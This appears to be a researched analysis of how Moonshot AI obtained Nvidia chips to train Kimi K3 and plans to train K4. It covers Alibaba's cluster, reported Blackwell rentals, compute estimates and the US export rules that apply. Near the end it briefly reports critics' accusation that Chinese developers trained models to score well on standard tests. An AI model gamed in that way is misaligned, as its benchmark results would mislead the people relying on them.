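The criticism applies better to Alibaba's original investment than to the reported agreement. In early 2024 Alibaba provided much of Moonshot's funding, and if part of it was credits, Moonshot could only spend that part with Alibaba. By 2026 Moonshot was raising much larger sums from investors including Meituan, the state-owned telephone company China Mobile and a CITIC investment fund. When Moonshot pays Alibaba with their money, Alibaba receives cash it did not provide. The rent would also be only about 1 percent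 of Alibaba's cloud revenue, so it could account for very little of the division's growth.

Alibaba would still lose both a customer and the value of its shares in Moonshot if the start-up ran out of money. The shares would be the larger loss, because Alibaba could rent the chips to someone else or give them to the Qwen team.

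## Did Moonshot also use Blackwell chips, and what does it want for its next model?

Moonshot probably trained K3 partly on Blackwell chips. Three people with knowledge of the matter told The Information that it did, and a White House official had made a similar accusation a week earlier. Much of the training could still have run on Alibaba's Hopper chips, because a company can run different stages of training on different clusters. Moonshot now wants more Blackwell chips for its next major model, Kimi K4. Two people told The Information that K4 would be significantly larger than K3.

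### The accounts from July

Kratsios made his accusation on X on 22 July, six days after Moonshot launched K3. According to Quartz (2026), he wrote that the company "acquired GB300-equipped servers and has accessed GB300s in Thailand", "likely" to train its models. The GB300 combines Nvidia's most powerful Blackwell GPUs with general-purpose processors. Nvidia normally sells it in racks of 72 GPUs with very fast links between them.

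Kratsios made two claims in that sentence, and some retellings merged them. He wrote that Moonshot had acquired servers, without saying where, and that it had used chips in Thailand. Quartz summarized him as saying that Moonshot acquired the servers in Thailand. OODA Loop reported him as saying that Moonshot trained K3 there, although he wrote only that it had "likely" trained AI models. The distinction between acquiring servers and using chips in Thailand matters because US rules treat buying chips differently from renting them abroad.

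Neither Quartz nor Reuters reported any evidence for the accusation beyond the post. Kratsios may have had intelligence he couldn't publish, but he was also making a political case against Moonshot, which he accused in the same post of copying an American model through distillation. The Information reported that the Commerce Department was still formally investigating that week whether Chinese firms like Moonshot had access to advanced American chips.

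The replies to Kratsios barely addressed the chips. A Chinese embassy spokesperson called his comments "entirely unfounded" but then spoke about intellectual property, according to The Standard's *US accuses China's Moonshot of stealing from Anthropic's Fable*. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, argued for embracing Chinese AI instead of banning it, according to The Next Web's *White House accuses Moonshot of distilling Anthropic’s Fable to build Kimi K3*. His argument is about policy and doesn't depend on whether Moonshot had the chips.

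The Information's more detailed account cites sources who said Moonshot trained K3 on Nvidia chips, including Blackwells. The publication said this confirmed part of Kratsios's post. According to Ferreira's summary of the report, Moonshot turned to two Chinese firms that had Blackwell chips in their own data centres. Neither firm had enough for K3, so Moonshot had to connect many eight-chip servers, including servers in different data centres. It reportedly relied on H20s to serve the model.

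Bloomberg's source for another channel for Blackwell chips did not say whether Moonshot rented or bought them. Reuters' summary places the channel in Southeast Asia, but The Next Web attributes that claim to the White House, so it is unclear whether the source independently named the region. The source also spoke to Bloomberg after Kratsios published his accusation.

| Account | Date in 2026 | Chips | Place | Bought or rented |
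|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kratsios | 22 July | GB300 | Thailand, for some of them | "Acquired" servers and "accessed" others |
| The Information, citing three people | By 29 July | Blackwell, in eight-chip servers | Data centres of two Chinese firms | Moonshot used other firms' chips |
| Bloomberg, citing one person | 30 July | Blackwell | Southeast Asia | Not specified |
| Bloomberg, citing documents | 10 November | B300 | Qingyang, China | Rented, but Moonshot disputes the documents |

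Other Chinese companies had already found Blackwell chips in Southeast Asia. INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up, gained access to about 2,300 of them through a company in Jakarta, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI startup gets access to 2,300 banned Blackwell GPUs*. The Jakarta company had 32 racks, each with 72 chips. One rental of that size could have been enough for K3. At 35 percent utilisation, 2,300 Blackwell chips could do its pre-training in about two months if Moonshot used 15.5 trillion tokens, or four months if it used 30 trillion.

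By May 2026 US officials suspected that smugglers had sent Nvidia chips to Alibaba through Thailand, according to The Star's *US learnt to suspect Nvidia chips were smuggled to Alibaba via Thailand* (2026). If so, Alibaba might also have been involved in Moonshot's access to chips through Thailand, but no one has publicly connected the smuggled chips with Moonshot.

### How the accounts fit together

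A Blackwell cluster for K3 could have been much smaller than 20,000 chips. A B300 can perform about 2,250 trillion FLOP a second in 16-bit arithmetic, 2.3 times as many as an H200. To pre-train K3 in 90 days at 35 percent utilisation, Moonshot would have needed about 1,600 B300s for 15.5 trillion tokens, 3,100 for 30 trillion or 5,100 for 50 trillion. At eight chips per server, that is 200 to 640 servers. Two firms could plausibly have had that many between them when neither had enough alone.

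Moonshot could also have pre-trained K3 on Alibaba's Hopper chips and used Blackwell chips for reinforcement learning, which can run on scattered servers. In that case, The Information's sources would be right that Moonshot trained K3 on chips including Blackwell ones, and Bloomberg's sources would be right that the Alibaba cluster was a key portion of Moonshot's computing power.

Moonshot may instead have trained K3 mainly on Blackwell chips and used Alibaba's cluster to serve it. This would fit the report that Moonshot serves its models on H20s, if Alibaba's chips were H20s and Bloomberg's sources were wrong to call them H200s.

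Pre-training a single model across data centres is possible but hard. The chips that share a layer's experts exchange so much data that they need to be in the same building. Moonshot could put a full copy of K3 in each data centre and combine the gradients after every step. But at 2 bytes per parameter, the gradients come to 5.6 terabytes, and sending them over a one-terabit-per-second connection would take about 45 seconds.

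It would be easier to put some of K3's layers in one data centre and the rest in another. Each token would require sending 7,168 numbers, or about 14 kilobytes, between them. Training on 15.5 trillion tokens in 90 days would send roughly 29 gigabytes a second in each direction, about a quarter of what the same connection can carry. K3's layers also use results from much earlier layers, which would increase the traffic. It's unclear from the accounts which method Moonshot used, or whether servers in different data centres worked on the same stage.

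The accounts conflict if Moonshot trained K3 entirely on Alibaba's Hopper chips, because The Information's sources would then be wrong about the Blackwell chips.

Kratsios and The Information may also have been describing different hardware. GB300s usually come in 72-chip racks, and eight-chip servers normally contain B200s or B300s. Kratsios also mentioned Thailand, while The Information's sources described two Chinese firms' data centres. Moonshot could have used both, but The Information's report doesn't confirm the Thai part of the accusation, which therefore rests mainly on Kratsios's word.

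### The servers in Qingyang

The financing documents that Bloomberg reported in November are more specific than anything published in July. According to the documents, Moonshot signed a contract in August to rent 32 Super Micro servers with B300 chips in Qingyang, a national computing hub in western China. They put the rent at 432 million yuan ($64.8 million), or about $2 million per server.

Lingmeixin, a Beijing company whose website describes it as a distributor of DJI drones, owns the servers. Stan explains that the company borrowed 200 million yuan from a Beijing bank to buy them and offered both the servers and the Moonshot contract as security. It bought them from a company that mainly sells alcoholic drinks. The documents don't show where that company got the servers, and Bloomberg couldn't confirm whether anyone had a US export licence for them. Nvidia and Super Micro both denied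 doing business with the firms involved.

Moonshot denies any business relationship with the servers' owner and said it had not taken part in or approved the financing. If that is right, Moonshot did not sign the contract that helped secure the loan. It might still have used the servers through another company, but then the documents would be wrong about who signed the contract. Moonshot's name disappeared from the records after Bloomberg asked for comment. Someone could have been correcting a mistake or hiding a real customer, so the removal is weak evidence for either explanation.

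The high price is believable in the Chinese market. *倒卖B300*, an article on the grey market in the Chinese business magazine 财经杂志, reported that sellers in Shenzhen asked 5.5 to 7 million yuan for a B300 server in April, more than 15 million in September and more than 17 million on 10 October. Bloomberg estimated that the rent was about 4.5 times the American rate. At the American rate, each server would cost about $450,000 over the contract period. That is not far below the factory price of about $550,000 given in *倒卖B300*, so the contract probably runs for two years or more.

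At 13.5 million yuan per server, Moonshot's rent would have been of the same order of magnitude as the Chinese purchase price. The company might still prefer to rent. Many Chinese technology companies avoid owning Nvidia hardware directly because they fear US sanctions, according to The Standard's *Prices of Nvidia's B300 server at US$1 million in China*.

But paperwork in this trade isn't always reliable. One middleman told 财经杂志 that a supposed buyer had sent him fake bank records. The middleman had not completed a sale after two months of trying. There is no evidence that anyone forged the Qingyang documents, but a payment record or confirmation from the data centre would make them stronger evidence.

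The Qingyang servers are a small addition to the reported Alibaba cluster. Super Micro's standard B300 system holds eight chips (Supermicro, 2025), so 32 servers would hold 256. The servers would fit in four racks if they used the company's densest liquid-cooled design for ordinary racks. The table compares them with 20,000 Hopper chips.

| | Qingyang servers | 20,000 H200s | 20,000 H20s |
|---|---|---|---|
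| Number of chips | 256 | 20,000 | 20,000 |
| Peak 16-bit speed (billion billion FLOP a second) | 0.58 | 19.8 | 3.0 |
| Days to pre-train K3 on 30 trillion tokens at 35% utilisation | 1,077 | 31 | 210 |

The 256 chips would have about 3 percent of the arithmetic speed of 20,000 H200s, or about a fifth of the speed of 20,000 H20s. Moonshot could not have used them to train the original K3, because it released that model before the date of the contract. It could have used them for experiments or to help post-train K3.1 Pro, which it announced in October.

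The most natural use for them is serving the model to users. On 19 July, Moonshot AI stopped taking new subscribers and said it was expanding its capacity at full speed. But SemiAnalysis measured about eight long coding sessions per server, so 32 servers would support only about 256 at once, which would do little to relieve the capacity shortage.

### Kimi K4

Moonshot was already discussing K4 less than two weeks after launching K3. Little is known about K4 beyond its size relative to K3. The published details from The Information's sources include no parameter count, number of training tokens or release date, and the sources were describing plans that Moonshot may have since changed.

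Moonshot had not announced K4 by early December, and its newest major release was K3.1 Pro. China Daily's *Moonshot AI launches upgraded Kimi model* (2026) describes improvements in coding, financial research and 3D design, along with deliberate limits on the model's ability to carry out cyberattacks. Moonshot may have released K3.1 Pro partly because it lacked the chips for K4, but companies often improve an existing model while preparing a new one.

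#### What a larger model would need

Suppose that K4 is twice as large as K3, with 5.6 trillion parameters in total and 208 billion activated for each token. If Moonshot trained K3 on 30 trillion tokens, it might train K4 on the same amount or double that too. With 60 trillion tokens, the formula for training compute gives:

6 × 208 billion × 60 trillion ≈ 7.5 × 10^25 FLOP

That is four times the estimate for K3, because both the activated parameters and the tokens have doubled. At 35 percent utilisation, one H200 performs about 2.7 × 10^21 FLOP in 90 days, so the run would need about 28,000 H200s. A B300 performs about 6.1 × 10^21 in the same time.

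| K4 training tokens | Training compute | H200s needed for 90 days | B300s needed for 90 days | Days on 20,000 H200s | Days on 20,000 H20s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 trillion | 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP | 14,000 | 6,100 | 63 | 419 |
| 60 trillion | 7.5 × 10^25 FLOP | 28,000 | 12,300 | 125 | 838 |

If Alibaba's chips are H200s, Moonshot could pre-train even the version that needs more computing power on them in about four months. It would still have good reasons to want more chips, since it couldn't use the cluster for anything else during the run. The companies that Denain and Wu studied spent 10 to 23 percent of their research computing budgets on final training runs. If Moonshot did the same and trained one such model a year, it would need 30,000 to 72,000 H200s all year, not counting the chips needed to serve customers.

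If Alibaba's chips are H20s, the same run would take more than two years, and Moonshot could hardly train K4 without another cluster. That would help explain its search for Blackwell chips. But the search is weak evidence that Alibaba's chips are H20s, because nearly any AI company would want faster chips.

The result depends most on the number of parameters activated per token. Moonshot could double K4's total size by adding experts while still activating 104 billion parameters per token. Pre-training on 30 trillion tokens would then take about as much computation as K3's, equivalent to running 7,000 H200s for 90 days. "Significantly larger" may therefore mean a much more expensive model or one that mainly needs more memory.

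Memory is one reason for wanting Blackwell chips in particular. If K4 were twice the size of K3, its files would take up about 3.1 terabytes. One copy would need at least three eight-chip H200 servers or two eight-chip B300 servers, but it would fit in one GB300 rack, which has about 20 terabytes of GPU memory.

The rack's links also suit a mixture-of-experts model. By SemiAnalysis's formula for K3, sending data to the experts takes nearly five times as long as their arithmetic when B300s in different servers communicate at 100 gigabytes a second. Inside a GB300 rack, sending takes about 0.6 times as long as the arithmetic, so the chips can finish sending while they calculate. Nvidia said this kind of 72-chip rack served an earlier Moonshot model, Kimi K2 Thinking, ten times better than the previous generation did, according to ARY News' *Nvidia servers speed up AI models from China's Moonshoot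 AI* (2025). That figure comes from the seller, and training would not necessarily improve by as much.

### The search for chips since July

None of the rentals reported since July would have been large enough to train the K4 in this example. The Qingyang servers would provide 256 chips. The Indonesian deal that Moonshot reportedly dropped was worth $150 million, enough to rent about 600 B300s at the Qingyang price, or 2,700 at the American rate for the same period. Even 2,700 is less than half of the 6,100 needed for the cheaper version of K4. Moonshot's enquiries in Europe were mainly about running its models.

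Large clusters have also become harder to rent outside China. On 4 December SemiAnalysis reported that average contract prices for B300s and GB300s had fallen 10 percent in November. IT之家's *马斯克在线急租现成的英伟达GB300算力，专供Grok推理* (2026) reports that Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX was looking for GB300s to rent, replied that large clusters with fast networks were getting much more expensive. He said that only clusters of fewer than about 5,000 chips, which have less need for a fast network, were getting cheaper.

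Musk has a commercial interest in this market because SpaceX also rents out computing power. But if he is right, Moonshot may be able to find cheaper chips for serving while paying more for a training cluster. Both versions of K4 in the table need more than 5,000 B300s. Moonshot could use fewer and train for longer, or combine several small clusters, as it reportedly did for K3.

### The Hong Kong listing

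Moonshot plans to sell shares on the Hong Kong stock exchange, which would give it more money for computing. *Moonshot plans to list in Hong Kong within six months* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the company told investors in July that it might list in as soon as six months. Its annualised revenue had reached $300 million in June, less than the estimated $350 million a year needed to rent 20,000 Hopper chips at $2 an hour each.

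In early September, Moonshot reportedly submitted a confidential A1 application, which begins the Hong Kong exchange's review, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI reportedly submits confidential Hong Kong IPO filing* (2026). Osawa traces the news to the Chinese outlet LatePost. Stan reported that by November the company was aiming to list in early 2027.

China Money Network reports that Moonshot aims to raise $3 billion, while *Moonshot's $5bn Hong Kong IPO and the gap in export controls* (Constantin, 2026) gives a figure of $5 billion. China Money Network also names Goldman Sachs, CICC and Deutsche Bank among the banks helping with the listing. Moonshot could change the amount before the sale, which needs regulators' approval.

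Even $3 billion, the lower estimate for the listing, would pay for the reported Alibaba cluster for more than eight years at $2 per chip-hour. It would buy much less Blackwell capacity in China. The 12,300 B300s in the more expensive K4 example would cost $3.1 billion at the Qingyang price of about $253,000 per chip for the whole contract, compared with about $690 million for the same period at the American rate.

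Constantin points out that US export controls restrict China's access to chips but not to capital, so Moonshot can raise money from foreign investors more easily than it can buy Blackwell chips. But in July Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he was considering sanctioning Moonshot and adding it to a trade blacklist, which could make fundraising harder by deterring Western banks and investors.

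A listing would also make it harder for Moonshot to keep its chip supply private. Investors would want to know whether it can get enough chips for K4, and its prospectus would have to describe the legal risks of relying on restricted chips.

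## Was Moonshot's use of these chips lawful?

No one has publicly shown that Moonshot or Alibaba broke US law with the roughly 20,000 Hopper chips. Whether they did depends on which Hopper models the chips are, where they are, and who bought them and when. Moonshot's reported use of Blackwell chips is harder to defend, because the US government has never allowed sales of those to Chinese companies. But until November 2026, a Chinese company could generally rent even Blackwell chips abroad without breaking US rules.

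### US rules for each chip

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, decides which chips need an export licence. Its rules cover chips made in Taiwan with American technology, and they still apply when someone resells a chip abroad. A Chinese company can therefore break US rules with a chip that was never in the United States.

In August 2022 the US government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell H100s to China. BIS issued wider controls on 7 October 2022 and tightened them on 17 October 2023. The table combines the BIS rules with dates Nvidia disclosed to investors.

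| Chip | Sales to China without a licence | Licence needed and normally refused | Licences available |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | Never | From August 2022 | Case by case since January 2026 |
| H800 | Early 2023 to October 2023 | From October 2023 | Case by case since January 2026 |
| H20 | Early 2024 to April 2025 | April to July 2025 | Since July 2025 |
| H200 | Never | From its launch | Case by case since January 2026 |
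| Blackwell | Never | From its launch | No |

The 2022 rule covered only chips with both high processing speed and fast links to other chips, so it did not apply to the H800. BIS dropped the link-speed test in 2023, which brought the H800 under the ban.

BIS now scores chips mainly by "total processing performance" (TPP), which is a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it handles. An H200 working with 16-bit numbers has a TPP of 990 × 16, or about 15,800. In January 2026, BIS (2026) opened case-by-case review to chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. The H200 qualifies, with a bandwidth of 4,800. The H100 and H800 also qualify by these measures, although *Alibaba Bankrolled Kimi K3 With 20,000 Nvidia Chips*, the anonymous repost, describes the H100 as "barred entirely". A Blackwell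 B300 has a TPP of at least 36,000, far above the limit.

### Chips bought before a ban

Nvidia generally needed no licence to send Alibaba H800s before October 2023 or H20s before April 2025. The later bans did not make it illegal to keep those chips, because the rules apply when someone exports a chip or transfers it to a new owner. Alibaba could keep using them and rent out their computing power, and Moonshot could use that power without BIS approval. Alibaba would have had to check the rules again before selling the chips or moving them to another country.

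Alibaba's cluster could realistically consist of H800s or H20s, since Moonshot trained K2 on H800s and has used H20s for tests. That would also fit Alibaba's denial that it supplied H200s. H100s in China would need a different explanation, because the licence requirement began before Nvidia was selling them in large numbers.

### Chips bought under a licence

On 8 December 2025 President Trump announced that the United States would allow H200 sales to China in exchange for a 25 percent fee, according to a legal analysis on JD Supra. The following month, BIS changed its policy to match, in *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026).

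The seller must apply for the licence and supply certifications and supporting data. Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* explains that the easier review covers only exports from the United States to users in China or Macau. So Alibaba could not have relied on it for a data centre in Malaysia. A cloud company that receives licensed chips must follow any licence conditions, which could limit which customers it serves. BIS doesn't normally publish individual licences, so outsiders can't tell whether Alibaba had one or whether it allowed Alibaba to rent H200s to Moonshot.

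If Bloomberg's sources were right about H200s in China, a licence would be the lawful explanation, but licensed deliveries seem to have started too late for K3. Hoodline's *Feds Move to Choke Off Nvidia China Chip Workarounds* (2026) cites a Reuters report from around May that the United States had cleared H200 sales to about ten Chinese firms but none had been delivered. According to the anonymous repost, Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, told a House committee on 14 July that deliveries had been "trivial". The repost also gives a limit of 75,000 chips per approved buyer.

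Moonshot almost certainly did not pre-train K3 on licensed H200s, because Alibaba would have received them only weeks before the model's launch. The quantity alone would not rule out a licensed delivery. Ten buyers could order 750,000 chips between them, and an official might conceivably call a delivery of 20,000, less than 3 percent of that total, trivial.

Alibaba could also have bought H20s under a licence after July 2025. Those could have arrived in time.

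### Chips bought or shipped in breach of the rules

A seller breaks US rules by sending Blackwell chips, or unlicensed H100s or H200s, to China. Sending them to a Chinese company's office in Singapore also breaks the rules. Since 17 November 2023, sellers have needed a licence to supply any company headquartered in China, or with an ultimate parent company there, wherever the chips are going.

In January 2025 the Biden administration moved part of that requirement into a much broader set of controls, the AI Diffusion Rule. In May the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the new rule, and some exporters wondered whether the older requirement still applied to the most powerful chips.

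BIS answered them a year later in *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), dated 31 May. The bureau asked whether it was still enforcing the 2023 requirement and replied, "The answer is yes." Exporters had therefore needed a licence all along to sell to Chinese companies' overseas units. Greenberg Traurig's *‘Enforcement Pause’ Has Limits* and the lawyers in Liu (2026), *What does Washington’s latest AI chip guidance mean for Chinese tech firms?*, treat the guidance as clarifying an existing rule.

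NTD's *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Chinese Firms* reported that the Commerce Department had created the gap with its May 2025 announcement, and that it was unclear how many chips had gone through. Trump officials denied that there had ever been a gap, according to Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026). If an overseas unit of Alibaba bought H200s during that year, the seller could argue that the government had caused the misunderstanding. That might persuade officials to be lenient, but it is a weak legal defence. Hogan Lovells' *BIS's new enforcement guidance clarifies license requirement for exports* explains that BIS can take action even if the exporter did not know that the buyer had a Chinese parent company.

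The guidance has an exception for data centres that already have such chips. BIS wrote that genuine operators who otherwise follow the rules "are not required to cease the ongoing use" of them because of the guidance, "until further notice". This did not grant operators a licence or protect people who smuggle chips, so the anonymous repost reads too much into it when it concludes that Alibaba's cluster could keep running.

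Cloud companies and their customers can also be liable for someone else's illegal export. A rule called General Prohibition Ten bars people from buying, storing, using or servicing a product if they know someone exported it illegally, so a cloud company that knowingly runs smuggled chips breaks the rule. Moonshot's position as a customer is less clear. It would be in serious trouble if it had helped obtain the chips, but if it only rented time on them, lawyers could argue over whether it "used" the chips or bought a service from the company that did.

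Several reports about Moonshot's Blackwell chips, if accurate, could describe breaches of US export controls. Kratsios wrote that the company had "acquired" GB300 servers, which would be a breach unless someone had a licence. The two Chinese firms that reportedly let Moonshot use Blackwell chips in their data centres would also have needed licensed suppliers. So would the owner of the servers in Qingyang, although Stan reports that Moonshot denies any link with that owner. None of these reports concerns Alibaba's Hopper chips. The nearest equivalent for Alibaba would be H100s in China, or H200s that arrived before licensed deliveries began.

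### Chips rented from a data centre abroad

US export law was written for things people ship or hand over, such as machines, software and technical designs. When Moonshot rents a chip in Thailand, the chip stays with its owner, and only data crosses the border. BIS concluded in January 2009 that selling computing capacity in this way was not subject to its export rules, and confirmed that view in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*.

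A customer who rents a chip also can't resell it or take it apart, and the owner can cut off access. These limits matter little to a company training a model, because it can download the finished parameters and keep them after the rental ends.

Before November 2026, the seller of the chips had to check who owned the data centre and which country it was in. If a Thai company with no Chinese parent bought Blackwell chips for its own data centre, the seller generally needed no licence. The Thai company could then rent the chips to Moonshot, which needed no permission to use them. Kratsios's second claim, that Moonshot had "accessed" GB300s in Thailand, could describe a lawful rental of this kind, although *Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3* reports that he called it a breach of export rules. The Southeast Asian channel that Bloomberg reported could also have been a lawful rental.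 So could Alibaba's cluster, if a foreign company owned the H200s and Alibaba only leased them and passed on the capacity.

Such a rental could still be unlawful if the data centre's owner was secretly a Chinese company. The 2023 requirement also covers chips that are "for" a Chinese company. If a seller knew that a data centre was buying a cluster solely for Moonshot, officials could argue that the chips were for Moonshot, even though another company owned them.

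#### The November 2026 rule

The US government had been mapping how Chinese companies rent the chips they can't buy, as Stan reported on 10 November. Five days later the Commerce Department announced a new rule, which the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written (BIS, 2026). The rule took effect on 19 November.

Under BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), sellers now need a licence to supply chips if they know that a data centre will provide a large amount of computing power to companies that are headquartered in China or have a Chinese parent company. The rule also covers indirect access, such as through a middleman. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as a combined total processing performance (TPP) of 12 million, at one data centre or across several that work as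 a unit.

That is equivalent to about 760 H200s, or at most 330 B300s. Twenty thousand H200s would be about 26 times the threshold. The H20 may fall outside the rule because its TPP is about 2,370, and Nvidia designed it to stay just below the limits of BIS's 2023 chip categories, which the new rule also uses. BIS restricted the H20 separately in 2025.

The rule also covers data centres that begin serving Chinese companies after they have bought their chips. Data centres already serving Chinese companies have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions". BIS will consider applications case by case. The rule exempts computing power for commercial recommendation systems, such as those of online shops and social networks.

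The BIS rule applies to data centres "wherever located". Read literally, that could include a cluster of H800s or H200s that Alibaba runs inside China, even if Alibaba bought the chips legally. But BIS described the problem as data centres in third countries, so it may not intend to use the rule that way.

The new rule also requires licences for shipping advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, unless the buyer is an American company and the seller reports the sale. The Information reported that in the week of the announcement, Moonshot dropped its $150 million plan to use Blackwell chips in Indonesia. Even at the high prices reported in Qingyang, Moonshot could have rented about 600 B300s for that sum, nearly twice as many as the threshold allows.

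A rule from November 2026 does not by itself make a rental from early 2026 unlawful. But BIS also included statements in the rule about the legality of earlier data centre arrangements with Chinese customers, and Morrison Foerster calls those statements "contestable". The department may therefore argue that some past rentals already needed a licence, but companies would have good grounds to resist because of the department's own opinions of 2009 and 2014.

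#### Bills in Congress

The Remote Access Security Act would go further by treating remote access to a controlled chip as an export, as Ferreira explains. The House of Representatives passed it in January 2026, but it was not yet law at the end of July. BIS's rule partly overlaps with the bill by controlling the chips that go into data centres. A later administration could withdraw that rule more easily than Congress could repeal a law.

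A second bill, the Chip Security Act, would require exported chips to have a way of confirming their location. A House committee approved it in March, according to the anonymous repost. This could help establish where the chips in Alibaba's cluster are, but only if they were sold after the requirement took effect.

### China's limits on imports

China also restricts Nvidia chips to help build up its own chip industry. These limits are harder to describe exactly because officials have often instructed companies privately instead of publishing rules.

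Ferreira reports that Chinese policy blocks imports of Blackwell chips but not of H20s. But in July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged security risks in the H20. When the US government eased its H200 policy in January 2026, *Nvidia H200 Chip China Export Review Process Eased by the US* (Roy, 2026) cited a remark by the White House adviser David Sacks that China was "rejecting" the chip. About two weeks later, Reuters reported that Beijing had approved H200 purchases by Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent.

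Moonshot was not one of those three buyers, so renting from Alibaba may have been its simplest way to use H200s in China with both governments' approval. Renting chips abroad avoids the Chinese limits because the chips never enter China.

Blackwell chips in Chinese data centres would conflict with Chinese policy as well as US policy. But Ferreira calls it an open secret that many leading Chinese companies have access to them, and Chinese authorities had not cracked down by July. Some observers think officials are deliberately ignoring this so that companies such as Moonshot can catch up with their American rivals.

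### Investigations and penalties

The US government was investigating Moonshot in July for allegedly using GB300 chips abroad and allegedly copying Anthropic's model, according to *Kimi K3 under fire, Part 1* (Li, 2026). Bessent threatened sanctions and a place on the Entity List, the Commerce Department's trade blacklist, over the copying of American models, not over chips.

BIS does not appear to have added Moonshot or Alibaba to the Entity List, or fined either company, over these chips by early December 2026. In late November it added seven companies in Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand to the list, according to Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026). Suppliers now need a licence to send those seven companies anything that US export rules cover, and BIS will normally refuse to grant one.

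The best known of the seven is Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company that bought at least $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware between 2023 and November 2025. It rented some of its capacity to Alibaba, according to the anonymous repost. No one has publicly connected that capacity to the chips Moonshot uses. BIS cited only a "significant risk" that the seven companies would divert chips, so it could add Moonshot to the list without first proving that the company broke the law.

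Separately, the Pentagon added Alibaba to a list of Chinese military companies in June 2026, according to the repost. The list limits Alibaba's business with the US military and its contractors, but being listed is not a finding that Alibaba broke the chip rules. US officials' suspicions about chips smuggled through Thailand do not appear to have led to any public charge against Alibaba.

### What would decide the case for Alibaba's cluster

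Whether the use was lawful depends less on the number of chips than on which model they were, when they reached China and whether their export was licensed. Sending even one H200 to China without a license would break US rules, but sending 20,000 H800s that arrived before the ban would not.

| If the facts are that | then under US rules |
|---|---|
| Alibaba received H800s in China before October 2023, or H20s before April 2025 | No licence was needed |
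| Alibaba received H200s in China in 2026, or H20s after April 2025 | The seller needed a licence, and Alibaba had to follow its conditions |
| A company with no Chinese parent owned H100s or H200s abroad and leased them to Alibaba | The rental was generally lawful before 19 November 2026; to continue it, the data centre needs a licence by 17 February 2027 |
| An overseas unit of Alibaba bought H100s or H200s after 17 November 2023 | The seller needed a licence, even if the chips never entered China |
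| Someone sent H100s or H200s to China without a licence | The sender broke the rules, and so did Alibaba if it knowingly used the chips |

Alibaba could settle most of this by publishing the chips' model, location, owner and delivery dates, along with any licence. Moonshot may not know all of these facts, because a cloud customer can usually see what kind of chip it is using but not who bought it or how it got there.

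## What does the cluster show about the effect of US chip controls?

The controls did not stop a Chinese company from building a model close to the best American ones, but they have probably made its next model slower and more expensive to build. The reported Alibaba cluster is consistent with both, because 20,000 H200s would be enough to train K3 but are few compared with what the leading American companies have.

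### Opposite conclusions from the same facts

About a week before K3's launch, SemiAnalysis wrote that Chinese laboratories were "simply too compute poor to truly reach the frontier". Anika Somaia, who works at Google DeepMind, pointed to that sentence after Moonshot, which has roughly 300 employees, released K3. According to The Decoder, she argues that the export controls and the huge American spending on data centres both rest on the assumption that computing power determines how capable a model is. In *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026), Axios expected new American models to restore some of the lead, but concluded that China had shown it could close the gap quickly.

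Others see a company held back by a shortage of chips. Kyle Chan, who studies Chinese technology policy at the Brookings Institution, told Scientific American that the controls had constrained Chinese labs' computing capacity and that "they talk about it all the time". Bank of America analysts took a middle position. According to Tom's Hardware, they wrote that K3 showed Chinese companies could still make large gains through bigger training runs and better designs, despite limited computing power.

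SemiAnalysis's judgement has held up better than the excitement in July suggested it would. K3 was within three points of Claude Fable 5 on Artificial Analysis' index, but Moonshot acknowledged "a noticeable gap in user experience" in its launch post. On CritPt, a test of research-level scientific reasoning, K3 scored 23.4 percent and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 32.3 percent. Some critics on social media accused Chinese developers of training their models to do well on standard tests, according to Morningstar's *Meet Kimi K3, the newest Chinese AI model haunting Silicon Valley*. By early December, even K3.1 Pro was 11 to 12 points behind the top closed models. Moonshot has come close to the leaders without catching them, though the gap on any one day can mislead because companies release models at irregular intervals.

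People who say the controls failed may mean that the limits were too loose or that officials did not enforce them. If Alibaba's chips are H800s or H20s that Nvidia sold legally, the cluster shows only what the rules allowed. Smuggled H100s or H200s would point to weak enforcement, as would the Blackwell chips that Moonshot reportedly used in Chinese data centres. According to Stan, SemiAnalysis estimates that hundreds of thousands of restricted chips have already got past the controls, at least ten times as many as in the reported cluster.

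But smuggling has not made those chips plentiful. By October, sellers in Shenzhen were asking more than four times the factory price for a B300 server, and Chinese companies would not pay that much if they could easily buy one elsewhere.

### One training run and a whole company's computing power

In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), Anthropic's chief science officer disclosed that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP to train. That figure includes post-training. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said outsiders had generally assumed the models used more compute, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026).

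K3's pre-training took an estimated 1 × 10^25 to 3.1 × 10^25 FLOP, and reinforcement learning could bring the total to about 4 × 10^25. So K3 was probably below the same limit. That doesn't show how K3 compares with any particular Claude model, because Anthropic gave only an upper limit and said many of its models used considerably less.

The limit also applies only to "most" of the models, and the best may be among the exceptions. Vladimir Nesov makes this point in *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a discussion on the forum LessWrong. He supposes, as an example, that Fable 5 took 3 × 10^26 FLOP, about 16 times the middle estimate for K3. The table shows how long clusters of 20,000 chips would take to complete runs of different sizes at 35 percent utilisation.

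| Training run | Compute (FLOP) | Days on H200s | Days on H20s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2, pre-training | 3.0 × 10^24 | 5 | 34 |
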